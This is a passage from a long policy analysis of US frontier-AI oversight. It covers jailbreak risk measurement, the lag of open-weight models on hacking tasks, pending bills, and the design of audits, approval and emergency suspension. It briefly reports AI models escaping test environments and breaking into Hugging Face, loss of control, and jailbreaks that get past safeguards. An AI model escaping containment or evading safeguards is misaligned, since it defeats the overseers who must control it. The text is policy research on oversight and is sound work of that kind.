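Keeping test questions from developers is sensible, since models trained on a test will do well at it without being any better in practice. The classified benchmark in the June order goes much further. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and that no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. UK AISI shows that a government can protect its test material and still publish its scores, the design of the test and the main reasons for doubting the result. Outsiders know about the head start in Zero Energy because of that openness. If a similar error affected an NSA test, a developer could lose weeks of sales and never find out why.

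Officials also lack a way to rate jailbreaks. The tests described above measure what a model can do without its safeguards, while the dispute over Fable was about how easily someone could get past those safeguards. A useful scale would need to cover at least how much a jailbreak unlocks, how hard it is to find, how quickly the developer can detect it, and whether the same help is available elsewhere. As of June, government and industry had not agreed on such a scale, and none is known to have emerged since.

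A refusal rate is a poor measure of the risk a model poses. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would get through at least once about 59% of the time. The actual risk could be much lower, because real attempts are not independent and the developer might ban the user before the tenth. The refusal rate also doesn't show whether the model revealed something trivial or wrote a working attack.

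### What a delay buys when open-weight models follow

The strongest objection to holding back closed models is that open-weight models catch up, and nobody can recall those or keep their safeguards in place. Even a government with excellent testers would face this objection. If a similar open model is only months away, holding back the closed one costs an American company money and keeps a useful tool from defenders, all for a short delay.

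UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on 70 short cyber tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier. On simulated networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before it. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the most out of them.

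Kimi K3 fits this estimate. In July it completed an average of 17 steps of The Last Ones, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier. It completed the full attack once in ten attempts, 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But ten attempts is a small sample, and Kimi K3 failed to run its own code in any ExploitBench task, which suggests that it still lacked something important.

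Suppose a closed model is ready on 1 March and an open model with the same skill will appear on 1 July. If the company releases its model at once, attackers can start trying to get around its safeguards in March, and from July they can use the open model with no safeguards. If officials delay the closed model until 1 April, attackers start a month later. The open model still arrives in July, unless its developers were relying on the closed model's answers to train it. If officials delay the closed model until September, the last two months of the delay do almost nothing to keep the skill from attackers.

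By this estimate, GPT-5.6's 13-day preview covered about a tenth of a four-month gap, or 6% of a seven-month one. A 30-day review followed by a 13-day partner stage would cover between a fifth and slightly more than a third of the gap. Trusted partners can use that time to fix their systems before attackers have any version of the model. They can continue those fixes until the open model arrives, so most of their preparation time comes from the gap rather than the restriction.

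A delay is therefore worth most when safeguards are weak. Releasing a closed model adds little danger during the gap if the model reliably refuses to help attackers and its developer watches for misuse, but if a simple jailbreak gets past the safeguards, each week of delay matters. Monitoring has some value even when safeguards fail. Anthropic discovered the 2025 espionage campaign because the attackers used a model on its own service, whereas nobody can monitor a copy running on a private computer.

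Cost is becoming less of an obstacle to using open models. UK AISI estimated that an attempt at The Last Ones cost $85 with Opus 4.6, but $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker Chinese open-weight model. In August, researchers were increasingly worried about cheaper models like these, according to CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026). The attacks that the NCSC described in November suggest that this worry was justified.

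The objection is convincing against long bans on closed models. It is much weaker against a delay of a few weeks if defenders use the time, and it is no argument against testing, because officials need to know what closed models can do so they can warn people about the open ones that will follow. It also implies that growing capability will eventually push governments to examine open-weight models, which the administration's framework exempts if they are American.

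If the seven-month gap on simulated networks persists, an open model with GPT-6 Astra's hacking skill would appear around April 2027. UK AISI cautions that its measurements do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that began with Mythos, so such a model could take considerably longer to appear. But organisations relying on the delay should probably plan for spring 2027.

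## Congress, elections, public opinion and forecasts

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, so federal officials still rely on executive orders, voluntary agreements and export rules. Members of both parties have proposed ways to change that. The five main proposals would all let officials stop a model in some circumstances, but none is known to have reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Any bill that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

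| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Who is covered | Strongest power | State law | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger companies | Commerce can suspend a model's development, release or internal use | Displaces state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | In House committees since July; Trahan proposed revisions in November |
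| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs (D), Maloy (R), Beyer (D) | Developers of frontier models | Emergency authority to stop dangerous models | Sets a minimum that states can exceed | Outline published 19 November; bill text to follow |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Systems built with over $100 million of computing, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them | Homeland Security can order a shutdown | Not mentioned in the sponsors' summary | Introduced in July |
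| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations | No release without taking part in federal testing | No provision known | Introduced in 2025; sponsors asked for a vote in September 2026 |
| Senate draft | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Developers of the most capable models | Government can block a release | Overrides state AI laws | Under negotiation in September; no public text known |

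### What the proposals would do

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of the five. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

- Anyone who trains a model above the computing threshold must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents.
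- A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an independent audit every year.
- A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period must also hire an outside verifier, licensed by Commerce, to judge whether its precautions are adequate.

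The third tier goes well beyond California's S.B. 53, which has no such outside check. The bill also defines incidents more broadly. Loss of control over a model counts even if nobody gets hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to suspend a model on a preliminary finding that it posed an imminent risk of a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. This provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. If the danger remained, the Secretary could issue a final order for 90 days and renew it after making a new finding.

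A court could not review the order until it became final, except in a constitutional challenge. Fable 5 was off the market for 19 days, so under this bill, too, the episode could have ended before a judge reviewed it. But the bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who wanted to use export controls would need a different reason.

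The AI Kill Switch Act would put the Department of Homeland Security in charge instead. The department could order a company to slow a model down, limit access to it, suspend it or shut it down, and a company that ignored a shutdown order could pay up to $20 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that the triggers include a loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. Those thresholds are much lower than the FRONTIER Act's. However, the department would apparently have to wait for something to go wrong, whereas Commerce could act on a risk.

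Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed rules closer to a licensing system. Their bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme, according to LegisTrack. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Legisletter's *S. 2938* adds that nobody could release an advanced model without complying, and that each day of violation would cost at least $1 million. As summarised, the bill would require companies to take part in the tests but sets no passing score. A stricter system could come later, because the department would have to write a plan for permanent oversight that recommends "licensing requirements", as quoted by congress.wiki.

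The Senate draft had the most powerful sponsors in 2026, Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, but its contents were the least certain. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarised a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person who knew about the talks. The draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Officials could block models they judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the tests.

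*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. On 15 September, Thune was still wondering whether the bill would get "any traction", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

The summer's accidents gave these proposals publicity, but lawmakers had already begun work on some of them. Obernolte and Trahan had a draft in early June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The SAFE AI Act came later and seems to be partly a response to the accidents. Rep. Sara Jacobs complained in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*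 (2026), that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments.

### What Democratic control changes

Democrats won the midterm elections in November and take control of Congress in January 2027, when they will begin deciding which bills get hearings and votes. This matters a good deal in the House, where the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, said in September that AI companies "can self-police". Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing on AI.

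The most important change in the Senate is probably at the Commerce Committee, where Maria Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as chair. On 7 October she published a six-point framework, described in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Under it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would set safety standards for frontier models. Government and outside testers would examine the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers met the standards. Unlike the White House's testing framework, hers would cover open models.

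Cantwell has toughened her position. Earlier in 2026 she supported a bill to have the government develop voluntary testing standards. Her new framework still lacks legislative text, and a committee aide said penalties would be discussed later. She was not part of the talks between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar, so their draft may be harder to advance once two of its three authors no longer control the agenda.

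Democrats can increase scrutiny without passing a new law. Committee chairs can call executives and officials to testify, and can subpoena documents, including the administration's unpublished testing framework. The White House might resist, but a subpoena would be harder to ignore than a letter from five senators in the minority. Congress also decides how much money the government's model testers get. President Trump would have to sign the spending bill, but he also needs Congress to pass spending bills.

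Passing a new law is much harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will still need Republican support. Trump can also veto bills until his term ends in January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

### The idea of a select committee

Democrats also have to decide which members will write an AI bill. Representative Ted Lieu has privately suggested to party leaders that they create a bipartisan select committee on AI, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

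There is a reasonable case for a single committee on AI, which could build expertise and compare the competing bills. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, and a bill that gives powers to Homeland Security could involve a third.

However, existing committees would have to share a very prominent subject with a select committee, and their chairs rarely welcome that. The House also often lets select committees investigate but not write bills. The select committee on climate change that Democrats set up in 2019 could only make recommendations. An AI committee of that kind might spend a year holding hearings while the FRONTIER Act, which already has a full text, waited. If Democratic leaders want a law in 2027, they would probably do better to leave the drafting to Energy and Commerce and use a select committee only for investigations,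 if at all.

### The president, the states and the Senate calendar

In September Trump called warnings that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He added that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. This fits what his administration did in June. Trump objects to Congress setting rules but not necessarily to officials restricting a model. The FRONTIER Act would add rules and limit the discretion he values.

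Other Republicans are divided. Johnson argued that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China, though none of the five proposals is a moratorium. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to design the rules, some of which Congress could put into law. Hawley approved of the administration's informal testing but wanted a firmer process behind it. A safety law would clearly get some Republican votes, but there may not be enough to pass it, let alone override a veto.

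Preemption of state law makes it harder to build a coalition. Cruz wants a federal standard to deal with what he calls a "burgeoning patchwork" of state laws. Cantwell opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak. Some Democrats want uniform rules. In a statement published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a California Democrat, welcomed the FRONTIER Act's standards as an alternative to "a fifty-state patchwork". Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who helped write the SAFE AI Act outline, wants to leave room for Utah's own safeguards.

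The changes to the FRONTIER Act show how hard it is to settle which AI rules to leave to the states. The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Opponents quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called it "a giveaway to the AI industry". The bill introduced in July would stop states from making their own rules on disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting on catastrophic risk, but leave them free to protect children and to regulate how businesses use AI. It also drops the three-year limit, so the restrictions on states would last until Congress changed the law. Roll Call still gave the period as three years in September, which may have confused the debate.

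If the FRONTIER Act replaced S.B. 53, the largest developers would face more scrutiny. They would have to satisfy the outside verifier as well as publish a plan, and fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation instead of $1 million in total. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules, though a federal lawsuit would pause their lawsuits. But California could no longer pass a stricter law, which matters more if one expects Congress not to legislate on the subject again for the next ten years.

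Congress has been reluctant to override the states without offering something in return. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The vote suggests that a bill that only preempts state laws would fail, but it is weaker evidence about a bill that also imposes real federal duties.

Even popular bills can fail to reach a vote. In July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved an earlier AI bill by Thune and Klobuchar, but the full Senate never voted on it. Cantwell's bill to establish the government's AI Safety Institute in law cleared the same committee and also stalled. In 2026 Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI bills before the August recess to focus on children's safety. John Barrasso, then the second-ranking Senate Republican, said in September that he saw no proposal close to a vote.

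The Take It Down Act is an encouraging exception. Cruz and Klobuchar wrote this law against publishing intimate images without consent, including images faked with AI, and Trump signed it in May 2025. It had three advantages that a bill letting officials block a model's release lacks: the president supported it, it dealt with a widely understood harm, and it did little to slow the development of new models.

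### Public opinion

Americans supported AI rules before the events of 2026. In spring 2025 Gallup surveyed more than 3,000 adults, and 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Because the question included this trade-off, it is a better measure of support than simply asking whether AI should be safe. Gallup did not ask whether people would accept losing to China, the downside Johnson emphasises, and support would probably have been lower if it had. It also did not ask about licensing, so the poll is little evidence of whether people want the government to approve each model.

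Public support is a fairly weak guide to what Congress will do. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined nearly 1,800 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002. Even when about 80% of the public favoured a change, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time. That figure covers many kinds of policy, and a complicated new regulatory system is probably less likely than average to be adopted.

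Public support for AI rules may take years to produce a law if most people who want rules care more about prices or health care when they vote. Gun control followed a similar pattern. After the Sandy Hook school shooting in 2012, polls found that about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers. A narrower bill got 54 votes in the Senate in April 2013, six short of the 60 it needed, and Congress did not pass a significant gun safety law until 2022, after more mass shootings. Opponents of gun control cared enough to vote on that issue alone, while many supporters did not.

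Solender observes that Congress has most often passed large bipartisan laws during or soon after a crisis, such as the infrastructure and semiconductor laws that followed the pandemic. If that pattern holds, an AI accident that injures people would improve these bills' chances of passing more than a gradual rise in public concern would. The accidents of 2026 alarmed specialists but did not visibly harm most voters.

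### Lobbying and the fall in AI shares

AI companies and investors began spending heavily on elections before the 2026 campaign started. Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light national rules, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. The industry is therefore divided, although Anthropic gave far less than Leading the Future had raised.

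In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. After the June directive, Anthropic might reasonably want to limit officials' discretion, and it might also think only a modest bill can pass. But those limits would protect every developer, including less careful ones.

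The critics have less money but a broad coalition. On 16 September a group including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies sent the Senate a letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The group asked for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The FRONTIER Act would largely meet the first two requests but not the third. The SAFE AI Act outline, published two months later, appears to meet all three, though much depends on the final text. On the day of the letter, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan announced a similar appeal to the House in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026).

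That month, the companies got something closer to what Johnson wanted. He said he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House, and the roundtable at the end of September produced the six companies' joint commitment on audits and internal controls. Such voluntary promises can weaken the case for a law, because opponents can ask Congress to wait and see whether the promises work. They can also make a law easier to pass, because a company that has already promised to accept audits can hardly call them unworkable.

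AI shares fell sharply in the autumn, which could either weaken or strengthen support for scrutiny of the industry. Trump has called AI and data centres the "Greatest Economic Development Engine in History", and he may be even less willing to burden the industry if it seems to be failing. Lawmakers from places that depend on data centres may feel the same. But companies with less money to spend would have less influence, and voters who had lost savings might want tougher treatment of the industry. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act still published their outline in November, though they had presumably been working on it for some time.

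### What could pass, and what would make scrutiny recede

Only 1–2% of bills introduced in recent Congresses have become law. The AI bills should do better, because they have sponsors in both parties, while most bills have no serious backing. Their provisions can also pass in a larger bill, such as the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. Still, so few bills become law that there is good reason not to assume all five AI proposals are likely to pass.

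A federal licensing law before 2029 looks unlikely. It would need the support of many Republican senators and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Compulsory incident reporting, or a secure legal basis for the government's testers, is much more plausible because either would place fewer demands on developers and would not require officials to approve releases. The likelihood of an emergency power falls between the two. Trump might accept one that added to his options, as the Senate draft would, more readily than one that made his Commerce Secretary justify each order in writing.

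Scrutiny could still recede, most quickly if Congress overrode state laws and replaced them with something weaker. California's rules, and those due to take effect in New York in January, could then lose most of their force at once, and a later Congress would have to vote to restore them. Democratic control makes this less likely, although such a bill might pass if it included enough other measures that Democrats wanted.

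Scrutiny could also fade without any vote. If a year passed without another serious accident, lawmakers would probably turn to other matters, and the administration might let its reviews become a formality. Trump could also drop the reviews if he decided that competition with China left no time for them. No federal statute would stop him, since the reviews rest on his own order. The next president could reverse that choice just as easily, so developers could infer little from light scrutiny in 2027 about the rules they will face in 2029.

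If Congress remains deadlocked, scrutiny will probably not fall. The state laws would stay in force, Commerce would still claim the power to control access through export rules, and other states could copy California. Companies that oppose federal regulation might then start to want it, because one national law would be easier to follow than a dozen state laws.

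## What a scrutiny regime could look like

A national law on frontier models could require developers to report what they know, let in outside auditors or get permission before each release, or it could let officials suspend a model in an emergency. Most detailed proposals combine these designs. Days after the June directive, Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) noted that Washington could now stop a model but had not settled who should make that decision, what evidence should justify it or how the public would know the decision was right. The answers differ widely across the four designs.

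### Disclosure and incident reporting

A disclosure law applies once a company or its model passes some threshold. The company has to publish a safety plan and a report on each major model, and tell a regulator about serious incidents within a set number of days. It pays a fine if it publishes nothing, breaks its own plan or lies. It is not fined for releasing a dangerous model, as long as it describes the danger honestly. California's law works roughly like this.

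This design suits a time when nobody knows which dangers will matter most. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that this is why Anthropic at first backed only transparency laws. Rules written in 2023 or 2024 might have created a lot of paperwork and missed the real risks. Amodei says Anthropic has seen this with its own voluntary rules, where requirements that matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance effort. Congress can't rewrite a law as quickly as a company can rewrite its own rules.

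The weakness is that somebody has to act on the reports. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) compares AI with banking before the 2008 crisis and points out that finding a risk doesn't mean anyone will act on it. Supporters can reply that customers, insurers and courts also read the reports, and that legislators need this evidence before they can write stricter laws.

That reply works only if companies report comparable things, which is hard to achieve. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, and four years later the government had still not settled which incidents they must report. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a similar problem in a plan for federal rules that OpenAI published in June. The plan lists duties, but the most important ones depend on earlier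 steps that it leaves out.

### Independent audits

An audit law adds an auditor who can see what the public can't. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could work. The auditor examines models, training records, security arrangements and internal decisions, and interviews staff. It checks whether the company's claims are true and whether its practices meet the relevant standards. It then publishes a summary and gives the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator. A law could fine a company that refused an audit or misled the auditor, and a stricter law could order the company to fix what the auditor found. OpenAI's plan would not let the evaluator block a release.

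Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The first matches current best practice. At the second, which they recommend soon for the leading developers, the auditor gets more access and examines the whole company. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels.

Audits can take place before a release. A release review would probably have missed the test environment that OpenAI's models escaped from, but an auditor could have examined it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Axios in June that someone could steal or misuse a model before its release, so she would prefer regular assessments of each company's most capable models, perhaps every quarter.

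Companies may hire whichever auditor asks the fewest questions. Brundage and colleagues think AI auditing could decline into rubber-stamping, as they say financial auditing did before 2008. To prevent this, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published with Amodei's essay, suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign good ones to developers at random. An industry levy could fund the evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists proposes adding federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to the existing federal scheme. These centres do not depend on developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

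None of this creates more auditors, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. Developers also change their systems constantly, so a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. A law that began with the few largest developers and the lower levels of assurance looks feasible, but requiring deep audits of every developer would probably produce bad audits.

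### Approval before release

Under an approval law, a developer submits a finished model and may not release it until an authority agrees. The authority tests the model or relies on an outside tester, compares the results with a standard, and approves the release, refuses it or sets conditions. Releasing a model without approval is an offence even if the model never harms anyone.

The case for waiting is that some harm is permanent. Around 1960 a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held up thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, because she wanted better evidence that it was safe. The drug caused severe physical abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies, according to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), and few of them were American. But waiting can also kill people. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example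 of propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA first approved three years after it became available in Europe. By the estimates it cites, delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year.

Drug and aircraft regulators can run approval systems because they have four things, most of which AI lacks:

| | New drugs | Large aircraft | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed test | Controlled trials, with the outcome to be measured chosen in advance | Analysis and flight tests against published rules | Some good tests of hacking, but no agreement on what to measure overall |
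| Standard for passing | Solid evidence that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks | Catastrophic failures no more often than about once in a billion flight hours | None for dangerous capabilities |
| Deadline | The FDA aims to decide on most new drugs about ten months after accepting an application | A schedule for each project | 30 days for the first stage of the voluntary US review, none for the rest |
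| Appeal | A hearing at the agency, then the courts | The courts | None in the voluntary US review |

Congress could create a deadline and an appeal process by passing a law. The test and the standard are much harder to create. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) observes that experts disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about the endpoint of a drug trial or the airworthiness of a plane. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) states that no major jurisdiction has decided what failure rate is acceptable for high-risk AI. China's chatbot standard has pass marks, but they mostly concern what a chatbot may say.

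Even with an agreed failure rate, testers would struggle to show that a model met it. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in a million requests, they would need about three million random requests without a failure. Random requests also differ from those of attackers, who keep looking for one that works.

Reviews could also take too long. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, so if a review took ten months, an open model might match the closed model under review before officials had decided.

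### Amodei's proposal

Amodei's essay nevertheless modelled its proposal on aircraft regulation. Published on 10 June, two days before the directive against Fable 5, it argued that transparency was no longer enough because the risks had arrived. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) said Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

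The framework that came with the essay is milder than the comparison with aircraft suggests. It offers legislators a range of options, and it doesn't seem to make a developer wait for a certificate before each launch. Instead, an agency would read the published reports and could act if:

- the developer had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
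- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's or the evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases until the company fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Under one option, the agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk. That rule would have prevented Commerce from withdrawing Fable 5 just because officials found a jailbreak alarming.

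In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities. His second essay, in November, proposed five principles for legislation. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), these include evaluators who work inside the companies with access like an employee's, and a "speed limit" to stop AI systems from fully taking over the work of building their successors.

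Many people distrust these proposals because of who is making them. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, explains why strict rules might suit a company like Anthropic, which can afford compliance costs that would keep a start-up out of the market. A high enough threshold would exempt start-ups, so this objection depends on where the threshold is set. The objection is also a reason to judge Anthropic by the legislation it lobbies for, including the October bill that Hashim criticised as weak.

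The think tank also argues that a certificate would give people a false sense of security, because developers can't predict all their own models' failures. But certainty is too much to ask of a certificate. An aircraft certificate means that the plane met a known standard, not that it will never crash. Until AI has such a standard, officials in an approval system would mostly use their own judgement.

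### An emergency power to suspend a model

An emergency power lets officials order a company to limit or suspend a model when they have evidence that it is causing serious harm or is about to. It does not affect ordinary releases. The company has to obey at once but can contest the order afterwards. The order lapses on a fixed date unless officials justify it again. A company that ignores it pays heavy daily fines.

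Officials with this power don't have to foresee every danger before launch. It takes effect quickly on closed models, because a developer can switch them off within hours. The Center for American Progress, a harsh critic of how the administration has treated developers, accepts that a president may need a temporary power of this kind. It wants compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override to apply no matter which law officials rely on.

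The override would be weaker than it sounds because the president could veto it. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress can cancel an executive action only by passing a law. A better version would make the order expire unless Congress voted to extend it.

People who fear this power expect officials to use it on weak evidence, since a minister or agency head is more likely to be blamed for an attack than for an unnecessary shutdown. What happened to Fable 5 makes that fear reasonable, but it also shows that the US government already has something close to this power, with fewer limits. A new statute would reduce officials' discretion if it replaced the use of export controls for this purpose. If it only added another option, officials could choose whichever had the weakest safeguards.

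Suspension also comes late, so it works better as a backup to audits and reporting than as a substitute for them.

### Three ways to decide whom the rules cover

Training computation is the most common test of whether a law covers a model. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and so knows in advance whether the law will apply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that this test also keeps the burden small, because only a few companies can do such large training runs, and only once or twice a year.

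But a fixed threshold becomes outdated. The computation used to train leading systems has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which means a tenfold increase in about 20 months. Regulators also have no independent way to check the figures that companies report. A more basic problem, according to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), is that a model can get better results by working longer on each answer or trying many answers, so a skill that needs 10^26 training operations in one design may need only 10^24 in another. Ansari concludes that computation is still useful as a first screen but is not enough on its own.

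A rule based on measured capability targets the danger itself, and Executive Order 14409 uses one for cyber skills. But somebody has to test a model to find out whether the rule applies to it. This can discourage developers from testing, since a developer that doesn't look for a dangerous skill has nothing to report.

The third option is to cover developers above a certain size. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), written before Ball joined the White House, makes the main case for it. The paper argues that frontier developers are more like banks than drug makers. It makes sense to regulate each drug because a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But a careless bank's products can become risky overnight, so regulators supervise the whole bank.

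Regulating AI companies rather than individual models would address risks that come from a company's conduct. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice that an employee was sabotaging its safety systems. This approach would also avoid arguments over when an adjusted model counts as a new one, and it would cover small but capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the computing threshold that California was considering at the time.

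Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule applies to anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general AI, or plans to. A developer might try to avoid the rule by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. They argue that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that with so few frontier developers, such a split would be easy to spot.

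A rule for large companies will miss many of the developers that matter if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this, but argue that society would still need special rules for the largest developers, where new dangers are likely to appear first, and should invest heavily in defences against dangers from other developers. Mehta would combine the approaches, with the heaviest duties for "systemically important" laboratories and extra controls on any model that crosses a danger threshold in testing.

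### A worked example

Suppose legislators are choosing among three thresholds: 10^26 training operations, passing a government hacking test, and $1 billion a year in research spending. Three hypothetical developers each have a model that would pass the hacking test.

- Northgate is a large laboratory that spends $8 billion a year. It trained its model with 3 × 10^26 operations.
- Alder has 20 employees and spends $4 million a year. It took an open model that another company had trained with 5 × 10^25 operations and cheaply adapted it for breaking into networks.
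- Corvid has 150 employees and spends $300 million a year. It used only 8 × 10^24 operations, but its model works for a long time on each problem.

| Rule | Northgate | Alder | Corvid |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 training operations | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Passes the hacking test | Covered | Covered, if someone tests it | Covered, if someone tests it |
| Spends more than $1 billion a year | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
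| Anthropic's proposal: more than 10^25 operations, and either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The computation and size rules give the same answers here, but they would differ if Northgate released a second, smaller model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations. The size rule would cover that model, because it covers everything Northgate does, but the computation rule would not. Lowering the computing threshold to 10^25 operations would cover Alder if the law counted the original training, but it would not cover Corvid. A threshold low enough to cover Corvid would also cover many harmless models.

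Only the capability rule can cover all three, and it depends on officials knowing whom to test. They would probably notice Corvid because it has raised and spent a lot of money, but they might not hear of Alder until someone used its model in an attack.

This suggests using different rules for different duties. A size rule suits regular reports and audits, because a company has to know in advance that they apply and be able to pay for them. An emergency power should depend on capability, so it can reach a firm of any size. Even then, if Alder had posted its weights online, an order could shut down only Alder's own service.

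### Regulating uses or relying on liability

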